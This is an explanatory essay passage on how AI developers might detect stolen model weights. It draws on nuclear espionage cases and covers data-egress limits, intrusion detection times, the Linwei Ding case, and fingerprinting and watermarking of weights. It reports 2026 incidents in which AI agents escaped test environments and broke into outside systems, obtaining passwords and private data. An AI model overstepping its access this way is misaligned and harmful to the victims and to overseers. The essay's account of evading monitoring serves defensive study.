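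Selection bias also makes the lags look too short. Suppose that, besides the eleven cases in the table, eleven thefts from more than twenty years ago remain undetected. Their lags already exceed twenty years, so the median for all 22 would be at least twenty years instead of five or six. These eleven extra cases are hypothetical, but any undetected theft older than the current median lag would push the true median up.

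### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish.

The same reasoning works for spies if two sources have each produced a list of names. Let n₁ be the number on the first list, n₂ the number on the second, m the number on both and N the unknown total. If the second list is a fair sample of all the spies, the share of it that also appears on the first list, m/n₂, should be about the same as the first list's share of the total, n₁/N. Setting the two equal gives

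N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The Venona cables and Alexander Vassiliev's notebooks are natural choices for the two lists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cables name 60 people, the notebooks name 80, and 40 are in both. The estimated total is 60 × 80 / 40 = 120. Together the lists contain 60 + 80 − 40 = 100 different people, so about 20 would be missing from both.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person any more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful for these two sources, because a busy spy generated more telegrams and a thicker file, which gave both the codebreakers and Vassiliev more chances to come across him. Suppose there were 200 spies, half of them busy and half quiet, and each list includes 80 per cent of the busy ones and 10 per cent of the quiet ones.

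| | Real number | On the first list | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy spies | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Quiet spies | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 90 | 90 | 65 |

The formula gives 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125. The lists contain 115 different people, so a researcher would conclude that only about 10 had escaped, when the real number was 85. The estimate is too low because anyone on the first list is probably a busy spy, and so is likely to be on the second list too. This makes the overlap m, which the formula divides by, too large.

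Spies who could not have appeared on either list are an even bigger problem. Vassiliev read KGB files, and the codebreakers could read little of the GRU's traffic, so a GRU agent such as Koval could easily be missing from both lists. Even a large overlap between the lists would not reveal him.

Some errors instead make the estimate too high. If a researcher doesn't realise that two cover names belong to the same person, the count of people on both lists will be too low and the estimate too high. The same happens if the lists mostly cover different years. With only a few atomic spies, one missed match can change the estimate substantially. Lists of 10 and 8 people with 5 in common give an estimated total of 16, but with 4 in common the estimate rises to 20.

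A better second list would come from evidence independent of Soviet intelligence files. The FBI's informants in the American Communist Party might provide one, since one of them led the FBI to Seborer when the decrypted cables had not.

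## How would an AI developer learn that its model weights had been taken?

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable computers can run the model without repeating the training. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, as with a warhead design. But weights contain much more data than the secrets in the nuclear cases, so the developer has some chance of noticing the theft while it is happening.

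### A few pages or a terabyte

The part of the Chinese document on nuclear weapons, including the W-88, was 76 pages long. Wen Ho Lee's archives were far larger, at about 806 megabytes. A model with a trillion *parameters* (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, more than a thousand times the size of Lee's archives.

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 gigabit a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

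| Material | Approximate size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 pages of plain text | 0.25 megabytes | 0.002 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Wen Ho Lee's archives | 806 megabytes | 6 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |

A limit on outgoing data would hardly delay the first two unless it was strict enough to stop employees from sending e-mail, but it could make stealing the weights take more than a week. Half a set of weights is probably of little use, unlike half a list of warhead dimensions, so a developer who notices the transfer on the fifth day out of nine can still prevent most of the harm.

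### What a limit on outgoing data can do

Suppose a developer's staff have a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of noticing a transfer on each day it continues. If the transfer takes d days, the chance that they notice it before it ends is 1 − 0.95^d.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send a terabyte | Chance of noticing in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 0.5% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 38% |
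| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 99% |

This optimistically assumes that a slow transfer is as easy to notice on any given day as a fast one. If the daily chance of detection fell in proportion to the speed, a transfer at a tenth of the speed would take ten times as long and be about as likely to succeed. The limit therefore works only if the developer can also spot small flows of data that don't belong. It also has to apply to the total data leaving the network, because a thief who controls many machines could largely get around a limit on each one.

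Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. It called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them so low that even an intruder with deep access to its systems would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed.

Servers that answer customers' questions are harder to restrict, because they have to send data out. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that hundreds of gigabytes a day often flow in and out of a provider's data centres. If 500 gigabytes a day go out, a terabyte of weights equals two days' traffic. The researchers are testing a way to check whether a server's answers are ones its model should have produced.

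Rinberg and colleagues also expect a leak that lasts days or weeks to give the developer's staff time to intervene. If it lasts months or years, the model may be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it. A warhead design becomes obsolete much more slowly, so China could still have found the W-88 data useful even if it had taken years to arrive.

A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. The contract worker at Los Alamos took classified files home on memory sticks, and a pocket-sized drive can now hold a terabyte.

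### Training methods are more like warhead secrets

Developers also have secret training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines how to protect these methods, or "algorithmic insights". A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but methods are spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories. Someone can reveal one in a conversation or by leaving it visible on a screen.

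A limit on outgoing data would not catch a researcher describing a training method over dinner, just as it would not have caught Peter Lee nodding in a Beijing hotel room. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought human spying was highly feasible for every kind of attacker they considered, from the least to the most capable.

The methods may also be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. Two years at that rate is three halvings, so a thief who obtained every improvement from that period could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power. A single stolen method would usually save much less. The thief would still need computers and data for training, just as a country with a warhead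 design still needs plutonium.

RAND's 2024 report on weights set out five levels of security. A developer can probably stop amateurs at the first level, and organised criminals or its own employees at the third. At the fifth, it might stop most of the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The 2026 report defines five similar levels for methods. The top two would probably require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, and some of this might be impossible without government help.

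The main principle at the higher levels is to let each person know only part of the secret. The Manhattan Project tried this too, though Klaus Fuchs still had very wide access. Dividing knowledge this way would shorten a developer's list of suspects once somebody else had revealed that a method had leaked, but it wouldn't help the developer discover the leak.

### How quickly companies notice intruders

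Google's security company Mandiant publishes yearly figures from the break-ins it investigates. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days between the start of an intrusion and its detection in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

The espionage figure is the better guide to stolen weights because many of the other intrusions involve ransomware, where criminals lock a company's files and demand money. Those criminals often reveal the intrusion to the victim themselves, which a spy has no reason to do.

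A developer would have to limit outgoing data to about 6.6 megabits a second to make a terabyte take 14 days to send, and to about 0.76 megabits a second, roughly the speed of an early home broadband line, to make it take 122 days. This comparison is too pessimistic in one way, since a steady transfer should be easier to spot than an intruder who sits quietly in the network. But Mandiant's medians, like those for the nuclear spies, exclude undetected thieves.

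In 2025 companies found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases. An outsider told them in 34 per cent, and the attacker told them in the other 14 per cent. Excluding the cases where the attacker told them, outsiders account for about 40 per cent. That is lower than in the nuclear cases, where the decisive evidence came from outside in at least eight of eleven, but it is still a large share for companies that own all the machines involved. The median time to discovery was nine days when companies noticed for themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them.

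### Linwei Ding

Google took nineteen months to discover that Linwei Ding had been taking confidential files, even though it had detailed records of what he did. Ding was a software engineer who worked on the data centres where Google trains large AI models. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), alleges that he uploaded the files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied their contents into a note-taking program before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

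Google logged file transfers and compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. While Ding was in China, he evaded part of this monitoring by having a colleague scan his badge for him at the office in the United States.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google apparently did not look into his earlier transfers. He resigned on 26 December. About three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investors' conference in Beijing on 24 November as the head of his own Chinese company. According to the US Department of Justice, Google searched his network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads.

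As at Los Alamos, the evidence was in the logs long before anyone read them. The FBI made its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

The US Department of Justice first accused a former Google engineer of stealing more than 500 files, then raised the number to more than 1,000 in a second indictment. On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the stolen material as more than two thousand pages about chips, networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The charges did not concern weights, and a collection of documents this small would pass under almost any limit on outgoing data.

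In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. As in the nuclear cases, it was easier to find out who took the secrets than to prove he took them for a foreign state.

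### The agents that got out in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI *agents* entered other organisations' computers, and the agents' developers were slow to find out. Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps by themselves, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody stole anything from the developers, but the incidents tested how quickly they notice unexpected traffic from their own systems.

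On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI did not notice for a week. By then, someone else had contained the attack and alerted the FBI.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests, starting on 23 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, staff had found six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, and Anthropic believed this too, but the test machines were misconfigured and did have access. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained passwords and reached a database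 with several hundred rows of real data.

Anthropic had records of all this for about three months, and once it looked, it found the activity in two days. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything. A misconfigured machine is especially dangerous when the setting at fault is a limit on outgoing data, because people who believe no data can leave have little reason to check whether any has.

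OpenAI learned of another incident in much the same way. On 18 June one of its agents got into non-public files on an Australian government health website while looking for statistics on medicine spending. OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds that OpenAI was reviewing earlier activity at the time because of the Hugging Face attack.

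| Case | Start | Developer found it | Delay | What led the developer to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads from Google | May 2022 | December 2023 | 19 months | News of his pitch in Beijing |
| Claude in three organisations' systems | April 2026 | July 2026 | About 3 months | OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI's agent on the Australian site | June 2026 | August 2026 | About 2 months | The Hugging Face attack |

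Routine monitoring didn't prompt the discovery in any of the three. But developers may watch the systems that hold their weights more closely than they watch tests. Anthropic says its tests ran on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and it has promised to expand its monitoring of tests. The delays therefore don't show how long a developer would take to notice a theft of weights, but they give reason to doubt that it would notice within nine days.

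### Warnings from outside

If a thief publishes the weights, the developer can easily learn that they were taken. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on an internet forum, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. A government or rival company would be more likely to keep a stolen model to itself, and the developer might then have to rely on the same kinds of outsiders who exposed the nuclear spies.

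An intelligence agency might read about the theft in another country's messages, as the Venona codebreakers did. It would then have to decide whether to tell the developer. The Army was slow to share Venona even with the FBI, and an agency would probably be more reluctant to trust a private company whose staff have no security clearance. But the agency could give a useful warning without revealing its source. For example, it could ask the developer to examine everything that left its network during a certain two-week period, without saying why.

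An AI developer might learn of the theft from the government. The FBI often tells companies when it finds that hackers have broken into their networks. In July 2025 the American government's AI Action Plan proposed a centre where companies and agencies would share information about threats to AI security.

By the time a warning arrives, the developer may have deleted the records it needs. Mandiant found that intruders using one stealthy piece of malware stayed undetected for an average of 393 days, while companies commonly keep their logs for 90. Half of the nuclear cases took more than five years. Keeping a brief record of every outgoing connection for that long need not be expensive. If a developer makes 100 million connections a day and stores 100 bytes about each, five years of records come to about 18 terabytes. (These numbers are invented, but they would have to be very wrong to make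 the cost prohibitive for a company that trains large models.)

Defectors and insiders could give a developer better evidence than an intercepted message. Like Igor Gouzenko, an engineer who leaves a foreign laboratory might bring documents, or even part of the stolen weights, which the developer could compare with its own. Running a large model also takes computers, electricity and staff, so more people may know about it than knew about a spy's reports in Moscow. But they may not know where the model came from, especially if their employer has renamed it and changed its behaviour.

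Thieves who want to make money also have to attract investors or buyers. Five days after his pitch in Beijing, Ding sent an online chat group a document that said his company had experience with Google's computing platform and only needed to "replicate and upgrade it". Google learned of the pitch within five weeks, although the indictment does not say how. A state intelligence service has no need to advertise, so a developer is much less likely to catch a spy like Fuchs this way than a thief like Ding.

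A thief who has no buyer yet also risks being reported by a prospective one. The government that Jonathan Toebbe approached gave his package to the FBI, though only after eight months. A foreign laboratory that is offered stolen weights might report the offer because it fears prosecution or suspects a trap, but after a similar delay a new model could already be outdated. If the intended recipient organised the theft, the developer can't learn of it this way because there is no offer to report.

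A warning also has to reach somebody who understands it. OpenAI told Australia about the June incident on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, says that staff checked the mailbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. They told the country's cyber security agency four days later and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. An engineer abroad who wanted to tell a developer about a stolen model might well have to use a similar mailbox, and would probably be less willing than OpenAI to give their name.

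## Can a stolen AI model be recognised by examining or querying it?

A developer that suspects another organisation's model is a copy of its own has much the same problem as the analysts who looked for the W-88 in China's nuclear tests. It has to judge from the finished product whether somebody copied the design. A model is easier to study than an underground explosion, since anyone who can use it can repeat an experiment thousands of times. How much the developer can learn depends on whether it can obtain the suspected model's weights, can only query the model, or can see only what its owner publishes.

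### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random numbers and gradually adjusts them. Each layer of a model contains thousands of *hidden units*, small calculations whose results feed into the next layer. The order of these units in the file doesn't affect the model's answers, and training normally doesn't change it. Unit 1 of a copied model will therefore resemble unit 1 of the original even after further training. If two models started from different random numbers, their first units have no particular connection.

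Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test:

1. Measure how similar each unit in a layer of one model is to every unit in the same layer of the other.
2. Pair the units off, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the pairs follow the stored order.
4. Calculate how likely such an orderly result would be by luck, and combine the results from all the layers.

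The third step uses a rank correlation,

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d is the difference between the two positions in each pair. With five units that pair off in order, every d is 0 and r is 1. If units 1 to 5 pair with units 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4, the squared differences add up to 22 and r is −0.1. Five units would fall into perfect order by luck one time in 120, and ten units one time in 3.6 million.

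The researchers tried the test on 21 published models with the same layout as Meta's Llama 2. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. The probability of a chance match was too small for the computer to store. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

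Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data by the same method, changing only the random starting numbers and the order of the data. The test found no sign that the two were related, so shared training data should not produce a false match. The test also treats a distilled model as independent of the original, because the distilled model started from its own random numbers. This makes the test the best available way to tell stolen weights from distillation.

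Someone who disguised a copy could defeat this version of the test, so the researchers designed a second one. It pairs the two models' units twice, using a different internal signal each time, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It also works on models with different layouts, and it still recognised a relative of Llama 2 after the researchers retrained any one of its 32 main blocks from scratch. It lacks the same mathematical guarantee, but it gave the correct result on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

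Cruder comparisons of weights can fail when somebody *prunes* a model (removes parts of it to make it smaller). *AttnDiff* (2026) instead compares patterns of attention, which are the model's internal record of which earlier words matter to the next one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, pruned copies scored at least 0.9879, while scores based directly on the parameters fell sharply.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

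Two models can be related without theft, because developers often build on models whose weights are public. In 2025 *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE might derive from Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5 14B. It suggested that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, building a larger model partly from the smaller one's weights, and accused Huawei of fabricating information in its technical report. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied copying and said it had developed and trained the model independently.

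The evidence was a comparison of standard deviations, which measure how widely the numbers in each part of a model are spread. A standard deviation is quick to calculate, but it reduces millions of numbers to one. Many different sets of weights have the same spread, and similar designs and training methods might produce similar patterns from layer to layer. The match is weaker evidence than a unit-by-unit comparison, much as a warhead's yield is weaker evidence than the exact measurement of a part. The weights of both models were available, so outsiders could run a stronger test. Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so even a clear match would raise questions about credit and licence terms rather than theft.

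### Marks placed in advance

A developer can also mark its model's weights before anyone steals them. For example, it can train the model to give a particular odd reply to a secret phrase. It can then send the phrase to a suspect model and check for that reply without seeing the model's weights.

Such marks vary widely in how well they last. *DNF* (2026) reports that after further training, one scheme's secret phrases never produced the planted reply, while a second scheme's always did. The second scheme also held up well when the researchers merged the marked model with another. But *KinGuard* (2026) tested what appears to be this second scheme and found that it was unreliable after further training and that merging quickly erased it. Each paper also proposes a new scheme and reports good results for it, so a developer would want an independent test before relying on either new scheme.

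A *forensic watermark* is a secret pattern of small changes to a model's weights. The developer chooses a large set of weights and raises or lowers each one slightly. To anyone else, the changes look like ordinary variation. The developer, who knows the pattern, can flip the sign of each weight it lowered and then average the set, so that the ordinary variation mostly cancels out and the small changes add up.

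If the weights normally vary by σ and the developer uses R of them, their average varies by about σ/√R. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a nudge of 6σ/√R for each weight, six times the variation in the average. With a million weights, the nudge is 0.6 per cent of σ, far too small to affect the model noticeably.

Their mark was 128 bits long and recorded when and where that copy of the weights had been made or stored. A developer can give the copy on each server a different mark. If stolen weights turn up later, the mark can show which server they came from and give an approximate date. Investigators of the W-88 leak could not identify its source in this way.

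Brown and colleagues marked one layer of a model, then trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3 per cent of the mark's bits were wrong afterwards, and an error-correcting code restored the whole message. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second. This is encouraging, but the model in Zhu's experiment had received 625,000 times as much further training. Brown and colleagues also didn't test whether the mark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it, and a capable thief might well try.

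### Asking the suspect questions

Most companies let customers use a model without giving them the weights, so a developer who suspects theft has to compare the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of whether a suspect model agrees with its supposed parent more often than with unrelated models.

Researchers send the same random, unfinished pieces of text to the suspect model, its supposed parent and a set of unrelated *control models*. They avoid phrases such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would finish the same way. They compare only the first token of each reply and count how often the suspect's token matches that of each other model.

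Suppose the suspect agrees with the parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300. The test divides the difference between the two shares by the amount that luck would typically produce:

z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) ≈ 4.7.

Luck alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 700,000. If the suspect had agreed with the parent on only 320 prompts, luck would produce the smaller difference about one time in six, and the developer would have learned very little. The suspect has to agree with the parent more often than with any control, and the researchers demand stronger evidence when there are more controls.

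They tested the method on two collections with more than 600 models in all. These are the results for the larger and more varied collection:

| Prompts | Derived models identified | Accusations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 77% | 92% |

Using more prompts made the accusations slightly less reliable, which is unusual for a statistical test. With more data, the test detects fainter resemblances, some of which come from similar training data or a shared speciality rather than descent. The choice of controls matters even more. When the researchers used only four randomly chosen controls on this collection, fewer than 10 per cent of the accusations were correct. Two medical models will seem suspiciously close if all the controls are general models.

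In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) check whether a suspect model shares the original's mistakes, much as a teacher might suspect copying when two pupils give the same wrong answers. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they select 40 to which the original consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives. They ask the suspect each question four times with the options in a different order, then calculate the share of the 160 answers that match the original's. In one example, a model derived from the original matched its answers on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched on 10.

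In a test on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, the threshold was set so that 1 per cent of unrelated pairs would be wrongly identified as related. Stemma identified 87.8 per cent of the related pairs, including those with models that others had trained further, merged or compressed. Four earlier methods identified between 7 and 19 per cent.

That gap partly reflects the conditions of the comparison. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), which describes one of the four methods, reported finding 88 to 94 per cent of the models derived by further training, but the same method found only 7 per cent in the Stemma comparison. Many suspects in the Stemma comparison received their questions in a different format from the original model. When Zhang and colleagues used the same plain format throughout, the best earlier method reached 82 per cent and Stemma 90. The models had at most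 14 billion parameters, and nobody had altered them to evade the test, so the results may not hold for a large model that a careful thief has disguised.

At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, model screening also has the base-rate problem that affects polygraph screening. If a developer screens 500 models and one of them derives from its own, it should expect about five false alarms and slightly less than one correct match. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing an accusation on their score alone, and the W-88 investigation showed how hard it can be to drop a suspect once he has been named.

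### Theft, distillation or coincidence?

A resemblance between two models has at least five possible explanations, and the tests separate some of them better than others.

| Explanation | Do the weights match? | Do the answers agree unusually often? | Is the developer's watermark in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Yes | Usually | Yes, if it survived |
| A common open model | Yes | Usually | No |
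| Distillation | No | Often | No |
| Shared training data | No | Sometimes | No |
| Independent work | No | Rarely | No |

The developer can easily check the second explanation, because it knows whether it built on an open model. It is harder to distinguish stolen weights from distillation using only the models' answers. Stemma counts distilled models as related by design, so a high score can't show which happened. Similar benchmark scores are even weaker evidence, since competent teams working on the same problems may reach similar results, as warhead designers sometimes do.

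The best-known accusations of 2026 concern distillation, and the published evidence for them comes mostly from customer accounts. In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. Each account therefore averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which would not look strange for a single busy customer, so Anthropic would have had to connect the accounts to see the pattern.

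Anthropic apparently detected the distillation within seven weeks of its start, much faster than most of the nuclear spies were discovered. Distilling a model through a company's own service leaves records on the company's computers, as Wen Ho Lee's copying did, but in this case someone read them in time.

Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by 25 June. They quote a Chinese AI expert, Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and saw the accusation as an attempt to hold back China's progress. In September, after American agencies issued an advisory about distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and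 Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, but this doesn't answer the charge that the accounts were fraudulent. Outsiders can't check how Anthropic linked the accounts to Alibaba, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic argued its similar accusations in February against DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot strengthened the case for American export controls on chips.

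Even accurate account records show only what somebody asked for, not how much the answers improved the new model. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3. AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that the Chinese embassy called this "entirely unfounded" and that Moonshot did not immediately comment. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reports that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities because the two launches were so close together.

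Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July. Anthropic could compare them with Fable's to look for stolen weights, but a negative result would not show whether Moonshot had distilled Fable. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that, the day before Kratsios's statement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed officials were "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. He was talking about distillation, which would not carry over a watermark hidden in the weights. He may have meant that the Chinese models gave telltale answers, but the report gives no evidence that would show what he meant.

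### When there is nothing to query

A government that steals a model for its own intelligence service or army has no reason to publish the weights or let outsiders query the model. The developer may see only the results, such as a cyberattack or a large volume of propaganda, and other models could have produced those too.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) considers whether a developer could show from an account's posts alone that its model had written them. Later training examples partly overwrite the traces of earlier ones, so a model's text should be related to the order of its training data, which the developer has on record. A model trained independently on the same documents would almost certainly have been trained on them in a different order, so its text should not show the same pattern.

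This requires a collection of text that the developer already suspects came from a single model. A state that uses a stolen model to analyse intercepted messages or find weaknesses in other countries' software may never release any text the model produces. Outsiders would then have even less evidence than they get from an underground nuclear test, which produces detectable seismic waves.

The developer would then need help from someone inside, but that person might not have to bring out much. An employee with access to the secret system could ask it Stemma's 40 questions and write the 160 single-letter answers on one sheet of paper. Distillation could still explain a match. A file with the weights of a single layer would be better evidence, because Zhu's test can compare individual layers. If the developer had watermarked that layer, the file might also show which server the thief had copied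 from.
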